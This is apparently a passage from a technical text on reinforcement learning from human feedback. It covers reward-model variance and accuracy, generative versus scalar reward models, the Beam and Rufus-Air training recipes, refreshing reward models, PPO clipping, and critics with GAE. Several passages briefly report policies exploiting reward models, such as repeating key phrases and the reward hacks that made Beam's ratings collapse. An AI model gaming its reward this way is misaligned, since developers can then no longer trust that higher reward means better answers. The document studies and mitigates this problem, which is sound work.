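If the policy's usual answers all score about the same, the gradient is almost zero, however well the reward model ranks them. Razin and colleagues prove that, for language models in general, the gradient also can't grow quickly from such a start. Raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least on the order of $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the scores under the starting policy, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. The bound also applies to the time needed to improve true quality.

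The three-answer example from the previous section shows that a more accurate reward model need not raise true reward faster. The policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The last column shows how fast true mean reward initially rises under the exact gradient.

| Reward used | Scores for A, B, C | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance | Initial rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
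| True reward | 0, 1, 2 | 3 of 3 | 0.45 | 0.135 |
| Compressed | 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 3 of 3 | 0.000045 | 0.00135 |
| B and C swapped | 0, 2, 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.81 | 0.189 |

Training on the swapped scores, which are the least accurate, gives the fastest improvement at first because it quickly moves probability from A to B, which is better than A and already fairly common. It does worse later, ending at B with a true reward of 1, while training on the true reward ends at C.

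Multiplying the compressed scores by 100 would fix the problem in this case. Rescaling doesn't help when most of a reward model's score range covers answers the policy never gives, which is why Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing variances.

Their main experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, using another reward model as a stand-in for true quality. One reward they tested ranked every pair correctly but had low variance, and it raised true quality more slowly than several less accurate ones. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the standard dataset. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was 0.94. These correlations come from a few reward models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect, so the exact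 values mean little. In the first couple of passes, one learned reward model raised true quality more than training directly on the true reward did, though with longer training the learned rewards levelled off sooner.

More recently, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, used the spread of scores within groups of answers at the start of training to predict how much each part of the reward would rise. Across 318 runs, these predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79, compared with 0.46 for predictions based on the best of several attempts. The rewards included judges' verdicts and programmatic checks. The result does not show whether quality rose along with the reward.

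High reward variance alone does not make a reward model a good choice. Razin and colleagues also tested four public reward models on several policies. Training with the highest-variance model produced the largest gain in its own score but not in true quality, because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model differed from one policy to another.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) examine which ranking errors do harm. An error usually matters little if the wrongly scored answer still scores below the policy's average, because that answer loses probability anyway. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help. In one of their simulations, the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. When the mediocre answer starts out much more common than the best one, it takes up nearly all the probability and training stalls. Scoring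 it −1 instead lets the policy move straight to the best answer.

A more lenient accuracy measure does not count a wrong ranking as an error when every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. Shang and colleagues tested it with 13 reward models and four small language models. It usually predicted the outcome of RLOO training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. A developer can still screen candidates with little compute by sampling several answers per prompt from the policy and checking how well the reward model ranks them and how far apart their scores are. But the most important check is probably a short training run, evaluated by people or by a judge that played no part in the training.

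### Scores or written judgments

A scalar reward model outputs a score without an explanation, and that score may depend on the wrong features. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *VRM* that mapping answers directly to scores can pick up spurious cues, which a policy can exploit by repeating key phrases or adding irrelevant detail. A generative reward model instead writes out a judgment before giving its verdict.

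*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to compare two answers in four steps. The model lists their differences and marks which are material, turns the material ones into a rubric, assesses both answers on each criterion, and picks a winner. It trains first on 50,000 worked examples, then by reinforcement learning on 5,000 comparisons that it gets right only some of the time. A wrong verdict receives no reward, and a right one receives more when the stated differences match reference evidence. Without the added reward for matching the evidence, the model could learn to guess from length or formatting and invent a rubric afterwards.

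The 8-billion-parameter version of Chen and colleagues' model averages 81.1 across two benchmarks, against 79.1 for the best scalar model they compared it with. They conclude that it surpasses all open-source reward models, but their comparison omits Skywork's newer scalar models. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style affects a reward model's judgments, their model scores 76.1. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists 92.8 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model on the same benchmark. Chen and colleagues also tested how useful their model is for DPO training, which puts less optimization pressure on a reward model than online reinforcement learning does.

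Weng and colleagues compute rewards without preference labels or a specially trained reward model. For each prompt, one language model writes a weighted rubric, and another writes code to check explicit requirements such as length. During training, a general-purpose judge scores each response against the rubric and separately gives it an overall grade. The reward combines both scores with the results of the code checks. On RewardBench 2, this method raised the judge's score from 80.0 to 85.1, close to the 84.1 scored by the much smaller Skywork model. Online training with the combined reward raised four policies' average scores on five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points.

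Generative reward models have no clear lead over scalar models in benchmark accuracy, but developers can read their reasoning and change their criteria by editing a prompt. They are slower, since a scalar model needs one pass per answer while a generative one may write thousands of tokens.

### How Beam's reward stopped collapsing

Reflection used a generative reward model to make Beam more helpful in open-ended conversation. For each prompt, another model supplied a fixed "anchor" answer. The reward model compared Beam's answer with the anchor on nine attributes, such as correctness, coverage, focus and tone, and chose one of five levels from strongly disfavored to strongly favored. Reflection mapped these levels to rewards from 0 to 1 and trained Beam with GRPO.

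These pairwise verdicts worked better than two alternatives. When the judge scored answers one at a time, the scores for each group fell within about a quarter of the available range. Using the judge's preference logits gave nearly the maximum reward for tiny or nonexistent improvements. Judges can favour whichever answer comes first, so the team kept the order the same for all answers to a prompt, which cancels the bias when GRPO compares them.

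With the first recipe, ratings on Reflection's internal evaluation still peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. For the second recipe, the team switched to stronger judges and anchors, and the ratings levelled off early instead of collapsing. The third recipe fixed reward hacks, and ratings rose throughout training.

After training on tasks that required follow-up questions, the model also asked them when they weren't needed. To suppress this habit, the team added two graders that reduced the reward, one for unnecessary content and the other for withholding an answer, for example by asking for clarification instead. The team weighted each grader's warnings by how often human labels confirmed them, and also subtracted a penalty for length.

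The three recipes aren't a controlled experiment because the team also kept improving the supervised checkpoint that training started from. One such change made later progress much faster under an identical reinforcement learning recipe. Human ratings do support the final result, with raters preferring Beam to the open model GLM-5.2 56.3% of the time, close to the 56.5% predicted by the internal evaluation.

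### The last stage of Rufus-Air

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler approach that uses a scalar reward model. Amazon's recipe takes an open 106-billion-parameter base model through supervised fine-tuning, six stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use, and finally RLHF. By the time RLHF began, answers had grown longer without becoming much more useful, and no earlier stage had checked them for harmful or incoherent content.

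RLHF is the last training stage because its reward is the easiest to game, and starting late gives the policy less time to exploit it. The order depends more on how easily a reward can be gamed than on whether a program or a judge gives it. Instruction following also uses a judge but runs early, since the model can already do most of the task and has little to gain from gaming the reward. This order doesn't protect earlier gains, because every stage updates the same weights.

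For the reward, the team used an open Skywork model with 8 billion parameters and collected no new human labels. It considered prompts from three public preference datasets and scored their existing answers first:

| Dataset | Pairs kept after filtering | Mean score, preferred / rejected | Mean tokens, preferred / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 / 12.08 | 1,055 / 624 |
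| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 / 2.95 | 439 / 373 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 / −8.41 | 79 / 73 |

(Scores are comparable only within a row, since Bradley–Terry scores have no common zero.)

HelpSteer3 had the widest gap between preferred and rejected answers, but it didn't train the policy best. The reward model couldn't reliably score answers to HelpSteer3's more complex prompts, so reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Chang and colleagues chose HH-RLHF, although training on its unfiltered prompts had damaged coding and instruction following. They give no specific reason for rejecting Arena Human Preference. Prompts from the instruction-following and tool-use stages were also unsuitable, because the reward model couldn't detect whether an answer met complex constraints. This weakness is partly visible in Malik and colleagues' benchmark, where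 the same reward model scored 78.4 overall but only 50.0 on precise instructions.

The run used only the prompts from HH-RLHF. The policy generated new answers, the reward model scored them, and GRPO optimized the raw score with a length penalty. On Arena-Hard v2, where a language model judges answers to difficult open-ended prompts, the win rate rose from 83.06 to 89.05 on hard prompts (5.99 points) and from 38.56 to 52.97 on creative writing (14.41 points). The other benchmarks monitored during the run changed by at most 1.3 points.

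These gains are large for a single stage with an off-the-shelf reward model, but an AI judge measured them, not people. The team also tracked the reward model's scores on Arena-Hard prompts during training, so the benchmark was not fully independent of the run. In creative writing, the finished model still trails the official GLM-4.5-Air, which comes from the same base model and scores 60.3.

### Refreshing the reward model

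As training proceeds, the policy's answers become less like those the frozen reward model was trained on, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that reward models tend to be poorly calibrated at high scores, the range optimization pushes the policy toward.

The direct remedy is to collect new comparisons on the latest policy's answers and train the reward model again. Christiano and colleagues did this throughout training in 2017. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described updating their reward models and policies roughly weekly with new human feedback. Meta's Llama 2 team also collected comparisons in weekly batches, more than a million in all, using its latest chat models so that the reward model would stay accurate on their answers.

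Each new round involves three choices, which *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* sets out:

- **Preference data:** use only the latest comparisons, combine all rounds, or sample from them.
- **Reward model:** use the latest one, an ensemble, or an average of the weights from several rounds.
- **Policy:** continue from the last one, restart from the supervised model, or interpolate between them.

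Restarting the policy discards any exploits it learned from a flawed reward model, but also its real improvements. Training the reward model on only the latest comparisons fits it to the current policy's answers, but it may lose what it learned about other answers in earlier rounds.

Beam's refresh was much smaller than Llama 2's. Every two weeks, people compared answers from the latest checkpoints with answers from other models on 200 to 300 prompts. Five people labelled each pair, and the team averaged the three labels that agreed most. It used these averages to recalibrate the reward model and the separate judge used in its internal evaluation. To recalibrate the judge, the team searched over versions of the judge's prompt.

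The labels also showed that coverage mattered most to people when the checkpoints were weak, but that as the model improved, coverage mattered less and focus mattered more. A reward model calibrated only on the early checkpoints would have kept favouring coverage after people had begun to care more about focus.

With a limited labelling budget, a team must also decide which answers to label. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on the same prompts but varied the share of prompts whose answers came from the policy instead of an existing dataset:

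| Share of prompts with the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |

Labelling the policy's own answers improves the reward model's accuracy on those answers, where training needs it, and doubles the reward variance. Doing this for half the prompts gave most of both gains and barely reduced accuracy on the dataset's answers. Replacing the dataset's answers for the last quarter of the prompts raised accuracy on the policy's answers by only 0.4 points and lowered it on the dataset's answers by 10 points. The labels came from another reward model, and the experiment covered only one round with the starting policy, so the best mix may be different for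 a policy that has already drifted.

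## Updating the model with proximal policy optimization

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) takes several gradient steps on each batch of sampled answers while discouraging the policy from moving far from the version that sampled them. Discarding a batch after one step would be wasteful because a language model writes one token at a time, so long answers are slow to sample, and extra hardware does little to speed this up.

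The limit is needed because the policy gradient is an average over the current policy's answers. After one step, the batch comes from a slightly older policy, and the mismatch grows with each step. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, say that repeating the plain policy-gradient step on the same data is not well justified and often leads to destructively large updates.

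### The importance ratio

Reweighting the old samples corrects the mismatch. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that sampled the batch and $A(y)$ the advantage of answer $y$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\,A(y)\right] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,A(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A(y)\big].$$

The fraction is the importance ratio. If an answer's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.13, its ratio is 1.3, and each copy in the batch counts 1.3 times because the old policy produced it less often than the current policy would. Before the first step, every ratio is 1, and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient.

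For whole answers, this correction is exact but very noisy, because a few answers with large ratios would dominate the batch. If each of 500 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the answer's ratio is $1.01^{500}$, or about 145, while a 1% decrease per token gives a ratio of about 0.007.

PPO therefore gives each token its own ratio,

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

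and adds up the tokens' terms. This ignores the fact that the text before each token also came from the old policy. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, show when that is acceptable. Writing each ratio as $1 + \delta_t$, the ratio for the whole answer is $\prod_t (1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t$, so the token-level objective has approximately the right gradient as long as the two policies are close.

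### Trust regions

How close is close enough? Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, gave a theoretical answer that built on work by Kakade and Langford in 2002. Let $L(\pi)$ be the estimate of a new policy's performance from reweighted old data. They proved that true performance is at least

$$L(\pi) - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\,A_{\max}\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

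where $s$ ranges over situations, $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible advantage in absolute terms, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Any update that raises this lower bound above the old policy's performance is a real improvement.

The guarantee is too conservative to use directly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ is 39,600 times $A_{\max}$, which would permit only tiny steps. With $\gamma = 1$, the usual setting in RLHF, $C$ is infinite. The practical algorithm, TRPO, instead maximizes $L$ while keeping the average KL divergence from the old policy below a chosen limit. The region inside that limit is the trust region.

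TRPO needs a quadratic approximation of the constraint and a special solver at every update. PPO replaces both with a modified loss function that works with ordinary gradient descent. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (2026) describes this replacement as a heuristic, which seems right, since PPO has no guarantee comparable to TRPO's.

### The clipped objective

For each token, PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

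where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The cases are:

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped | Clipped | Objective | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Raises the token's probability |
| 1.1 | +2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | Raises it |
| 1.3 | +2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
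| 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |
| 1.1 | −2 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 | Lowers it |
| 1.3 | −2 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | Lowers it |

When the ratio is 1.3 and the advantage is +2, the token is already 30% more likely than when the policy sampled it, which exceeds the 20% clipping limit. The objective stays at 2.4 even if the ratio rises further, so the gradient is zero. When the advantage is −2, the same ratio means that a worse-than-expected token has become more likely, perhaps because updates for other tokens changed shared weights. The minimum then selects the unclipped term, and the gradient update lowers the token's probability. Without the minimum, clipping would make the gradient zero in this case too, so the update would not correct the increase.

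A token's ratio can move further outside the clipping range even after the token stops contributing to the gradient, because updates from other tokens can still change its probability. Clipping also doesn't limit the first step on a batch, because every ratio is then exactly 1.

A fixed range of probability ratios also limits changes to the policy unevenly. A ratio of 1.2 raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.012, or from 0.5 to 0.6. If the probabilities of the other tokens shrink in proportion, the second change produces more than 100 times as much KL divergence as the first.

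Because the comparison restarts with each batch, the policy could still drift far over hundreds of batches. The KL penalty limits this drift.

### One iteration for a language model

The setting below comes from *Back to Basics*, in which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained a summarizer on batches of 512 answers with two gradient steps per batch.

1. **Sample.** The policy answers 512 prompts, and the software records the log-probability of every token.
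2. **Score.** The reward model scores each finished answer. The reference model supplies its own log-probability for every token, and the critic predicts the reward still to come at each position.
3. **Place the rewards.** The last token receives the reward model's score. Every token, including the last, pays its share of the KL cost.
4. **Compute advantages.** In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the sum of rewards from that token onward, minus the critic's prediction. Most implementations blend in later predictions to reduce noise.
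5. **Split and update.** The software divides the batch into two minibatches of 256. For each, it recomputes the token log-probabilities, subtracts the recorded ones and exponentiates to get the ratios. The policy then takes a step on the clipped objective, and the critic takes a step to reduce its squared prediction error.
6. **Start again.** The updated policy samples a new batch, and the old one goes in the bin.

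This numerical example illustrates steps 3 and 4. It reuses the earlier example's score of 1.5, $\beta = 0.02$ and total log-ratio of 5 against the reference model, but shortens the answer to three tokens. The critic's predictions are invented.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio to the reference | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| KL cost | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Reward at this token | −0.01 | −0.06 | 1.47 |
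| Reward from here onward | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| Critic's prediction | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| Advantage | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

All three advantages are positive, so the update makes all three tokens more likely. The first token has the largest advantage because the critic's value estimate was lowest at that point. The advantages stay fixed during the policy's gradient steps, and only the importance ratios change.

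### What four networks cost

Training with the Adam optimizer in mixed precision typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a full-precision copy and two running averages. A frozen network needs only 2 bytes per parameter. If each of the four networks has 7 billion parameters, the policy and critic take 112 GB each and the reward and reference models 14 GB each. The total is 252 GB, not counting memory for activations and text generation.

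Removing the critic would cut this to 140 GB, which is a large part of the appeal of methods without one. But the saving depends on the critic's size. InstructGPT had a 175-billion-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter critic, so by the same arithmetic its critic would account for only about 3% of the total.

### What changes from games and robots

Schulman and colleagues designed PPO for agents that learn from scratch. In their main robotics benchmark, they trained a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units, making ten passes over each batch of 2,048 timesteps in minibatches of 64, or 320 updates per batch. Their Atari settings give 12 updates per batch. For language models, Lambert describes one to four as common practice.

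Clipping improved average performance in a test on seven simulated robotics tasks with 320 updates. Scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. The average was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2. With neither clipping nor a penalty, it was −0.39, largely because the agent ended up much worse than random on one task. Replacing clipping with a KL penalty toward the old policy gave an average of 0.74 at best.

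A language model starts out far more capable than a game-playing agent, and only a small part of its vocabulary is likely at each step. Ahmadian and colleagues measured this in a fine-tuned Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. After the first token of an answer, the most likely next token held about 60% of the probability, and the top 16 held more than 90%. They argue that large, erratic updates are therefore less of a danger than in games. A game can also give a reward at any step, while a reward model usually gives one score at the end of the answer. And a game-playing agent normally has no reference model to stay close to.

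### Does clipping matter?

Ahmadian and colleagues tested their argument by running PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with a learned reward model and turning off clipping for both the policy and the critic. The reward curve barely changed. They then removed the importance ratio as well, which left a plain policy gradient with a learned baseline. If anything, reward rose slightly. Across all their models and datasets, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average.

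With two steps per batch, clipping cannot act on the first, so the rate on the second could be nearly twice that figure if the average covers both. The experiment shows that clipping rarely took effect in a run that stayed close to on-policy, but it doesn't show what would happen with eight steps per batch or a much higher learning rate.

The paper also reports that, with GPT-4 as the judge, the plain policy gradient beat PPO in win rate by 52.3% to 32.0% on dialogue with the Llama model. This gap is weak evidence about clipping because the two methods also estimated advantages differently. In addition, the PPO model's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against 39.1 for the plain policy gradient, which suggests that the PPO run had some other problem.

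Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) had put more weight on limiting updates in an earlier study with learned rewards, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. They trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and identified constraints on the policy as the key to stable PPO. But these constraints include the KL penalty, so the finding doesn't show that clipping in particular is the key.

The strongest evidence for clipping comes from training with verifiable rewards. The Qwen team's 2025 study, which introduced the first-order argument above, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without a critic, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With one update per batch, the basic policy gradient was the most stable method they tried. When they split each batch into two or four updates, runs without clipping collapsed early. The model was unusually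 sensitive to stale data because it was a mixture of experts, which activates only some of its weights for each token. Even with clipping, training needed another fix that kept the choice of experts constant during the updates.

PPO uses the importance ratio both to reweight each token's gradient and to decide when clipping should remove that gradient. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested these roles separately. They used GRPO with two updates per batch to train a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to make a target number from a given set of numbers. Removing the reweighting made almost no difference as long as clipping remained, but removing clipping while keeping the reweighting made training unstable. Only Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide advantages by their spread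 within the group, stayed stable without clipping for the full 300 steps, which the team attributes to its smaller updates.

Ahmadian and colleagues also took two steps per batch, so the number of steps can't explain why they could train without clipping. Their runs had a KL penalty, short answers and a learned reward, while the Countdown runs had a verifiable reward and no KL penalty. Any of these differences could matter, and no experiment here varies them one at a time. My best guess is that the size of each update matters more than the type of reward, because Dr. GRPO was stable on the same verifiable task.

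The two studies with verifiable rewards disagree about training with a single update per batch. Zhang and colleagues found that GRPO improved at first and then collapsed, because every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 did not prevent the collapse. Training stayed stable when they skipped answers whose tokens had an average probability above about 0.86, but skipping the same share of answers at random led to collapse within 100 steps.

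Zheng and colleagues found that training was most stable with one update per batch, but their loss also corrected for small numerical differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model. Without this correction, training collapsed quickly even with one update per batch. The GRPO runs on Countdown had no such correction, which may explain part of the disagreement, but not all of it, because the version that skipped high-probability answers also lacked the correction and remained stable.

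## Crediting individual tokens with critics and dense rewards

When an answer of several hundred tokens gets a single score and every token gets equal credit, a false claim in the last sentence also lowers the probability of the correct explanation before it, which adds noise to each update. Working out which tokens affected the reward is called credit assignment. Critics help by estimating the value of partial answers, while dense rewards provide scores within the answer instead of only at the end.

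### What a critic learns

The value of a partial answer is the average reward still to come if the policy finishes it:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[G_t \mid s_t\big], \qquad s_t = (x, y_{<t}),$$

where $G_t$ is the reward from token $t$ onward, after KL costs. The critic $V_\phi$ is usually a language model with an output layer that produces one number per token. It trains on the policy's own answers to minimize

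$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V_\phi(s_t) - G_t\big)^2.$$

Each $G_t$ comes from one sampled ending, so a single target can be far from the true value. But the prediction that minimizes mean squared error is the mean return. If the policy correctly finishes a partial solution 70% of the time, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the best prediction is 0.7. Long partial answers rarely recur in training, so the critic has to generalize from similar ones.

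Many implementations also clip the critic's updates. In the code in Lambert's textbook, the loss is half the larger of two squared errors. One uses the critic's new prediction, and the other uses that prediction clipped to stay within a fixed distance of the one recorded at sampling time. If the recorded prediction was 0.2, the limit is 0.2 and the return is 1, then once the new prediction passes 0.4, the clipped loss stays at 0.18 and exceeds the unclipped one, so the gradient is zero until the next batch. Value clipping limits how far one batch can move the critic, but it also slows the correction of a bad critic.

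### Generalized advantage estimation

A critic allows a comparison of the prospects before and after each token. The temporal-difference (TD) error is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that token and the value after the last token is zero. If the critic is exact, a token's average TD error equals its advantage, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, show. The alternative is to wait for the actual outcome and use $G_t - V_\phi(s_t)$. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, interpolates between the two. Without discounting,

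$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l} = \delta_t + \lambda A_{t+1}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Take a three-token answer with a final reward of 1 and no KL cost, for which the critic predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 before the three tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| TD error (advantage at $\lambda = 0$) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
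| Advantage at $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.756 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Advantage at $\lambda = 1$ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The calculation runs backwards. At $\lambda = 0.95$, token 3 gets 0.4, token 2 gets $0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.4 = 0.48$, and token 1 gets $0.3 + 0.95 \times 0.48 = 0.756$.

At $\lambda = 1$, the critic's later predictions cancel out of the advantage, leaving only the one made before the token. That prediction depends only on earlier text, so it is a valid baseline, and the average gradient is correct even if the critic is bad. But the advantages are noisy, because each one depends on everything the policy samples afterwards.

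At lower values of $\lambda$, a token's advantage relies more on the critic's prediction after that token, which reduces the noise but lets the critic's errors bias the gradient. If the critic had wrongly predicted 0.9 instead of 0.5 after token 1, that token's advantage would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 at $\lambda = 0$ and from 0.756 to 0.776 at $\lambda = 0.95$, and would stay at 0.8 at $\lambda = 1$.

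Lambert gives λ = 0.95 as a common default for language models. At that setting, the final reward's direct weight is about 0.6% for a token 100 positions from the end, and about $10^{-11}$ for the first token of a 500-token answer. The credit for early tokens in long answers therefore depends almost entirely on the critic.

### How a critic can ruin a run

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) show that errors in the critic can make PPO training fail. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics problems, with a verifiable reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under ordinary PPO, answers soon became much shorter and accuracy fell.

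The team blamed the common practice of starting the critic from the reward model. Both networks output a single number, but a reward model learns to score only finished answers. It tends to score partial answers lower the more text is missing. As a critic, it therefore predicts higher rewards as the answer gets longer, even when the answer isn't improving, so every token seems to help. If predictions rise by 0.01 per token, then at $\lambda = 0.95$ this adds as much as $0.01/(1-0.95) = 0.2$ to the advantage of an early token and almost nothing to the last few. The policy learned to favour early tokens, and its answers became shorter.

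To fix this, they pretrain the critic before reinforcement learning starts. They freeze the policy, sample answers from it, and train the critic on the actual returns. The loss first drops quickly as the critic learns the right range, then falls slowly as it learns which partial answers are promising. Stopping after the first phase is too early. In one comparison, accuracy after 100 steps of reinforcement learning was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150.

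The second problem is the critic's training target, which is often the GAE advantage plus the critic's old prediction. With $\lambda$ below 1, the critic learns largely from its own later predictions, and the final reward barely affects the targets for early tokens. Yuan and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets and kept a lower $\lambda$ for the policy. They call the combined method value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO).

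| Accuracy on AIME, a US mathematics competition | PPO | GRPO | VC-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000-token context | 5.6% | 35.8% | 41.9% |
| 16,000-token context | not reported | 38.9% | 48.8% |

The paper's headline improvement, from 5.6 to 49.0, appears to come from comparing the baseline at the shorter context length with VC-PPO at the longer one. At the longer length, VC-PPO and GRPO differed by less than a point on science questions and on programming.

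With the critic's $\lambda$ fixed at 1, changing the policy's $\lambda$ also affected accuracy, which was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. Noisy advantages seem to hurt a policy more than noisy targets hurt a critic. The prediction subtracted as a baseline adds no bias to the policy gradient, but at $\lambda < 1$ later predictions also enter the advantage, and their errors do add bias. Yuan and colleagues' argument that any critic can be used here without adding bias therefore holds only at $\lambda = 1$.

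A follow-up, *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), makes seven changes to PPO. According to the survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), one of them adjusts $\lambda$ to the length of each answer. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, VAPO scored 60.4 on AIME 2024, while *DAPO* (2025) reported 50 for a critic-free system based on a model of the same size. Training took 5,000 steps, and none of several runs crashed. Because so many things changed at once, the 10-point gap can't be credited to the critic alone.

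### Sampling the value instead of learning it

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) removes the critic by using the fact that a language model can resume from any partial answer. At each reasoning step, the policy writes nine continuations, and their average reward estimates the value of the partial answer. A step's advantage is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it, and every token in the step shares that advantage. The value estimates are unbiased even with one continuation, but using more continuations reduces the noise.

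VinePPO needs about 90 extra continuations for an answer with ten steps, so each iteration took up to five times as long as in PPO with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as long with a 7-billion-parameter one. It still matched PPO's best accuracy on mathematics problems in about a third of the time with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger. These experiments used verifiable rewards. With a preference reward, the reward model would also have to score every continuation.

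Kazemnejad and colleagues checked PPO's critic against values estimated from 256 continuations. When they sampled five possible next steps, the critic's accuracy at identifying the best one was close to chance for most of training. Its errors also grew toward the end of the answer, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data while later steps are more varied.

Standard diagnostics did not reveal the flaw. The critic explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, which normally indicates good training. But a critic could probably reach such figures by learning which problems are easy, even if it couldn't tell a good next step from a bad one on the same problem.

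### Critics that reason first

A larger critic may not predict more accurately. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained conventional critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict, from a partial solution, how often a fixed policy would go on to solve a mathematics problem. Critics of all sizes had similar errors, and results varied sharply between random seeds.

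They suggest that the task can require more sequential computation than one pass through a network allows. The theoretical support for this comes from specially constructed problems, so it doesn't show how hard it is to evaluate ordinary answers.

Their alternative is a generative critic, which writes out its reasoning and then gives the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. The prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because a strong model is more likely than a weak one to complete the same partial solution correctly. The 8-billion-parameter critic was first trained to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5, then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of $1 - (r - \hat v)^2$, where $r$ is the actual outcome and $\hat v$ the prediction. On average, this reward is highest when $\hat v$ equals the true success rate. The trained critic had a mean squared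 error of 0.051, compared with 0.129 for GPT-5 given the same prompt.

The better critic improved the policy modestly. With it, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO, 50.2% for GRPO and 49.9% for RLOO. It led on four of the six. Each iteration used about 2.1 times as much compute as in PPO, and the study doesn't show which method would score highest with equal compute.

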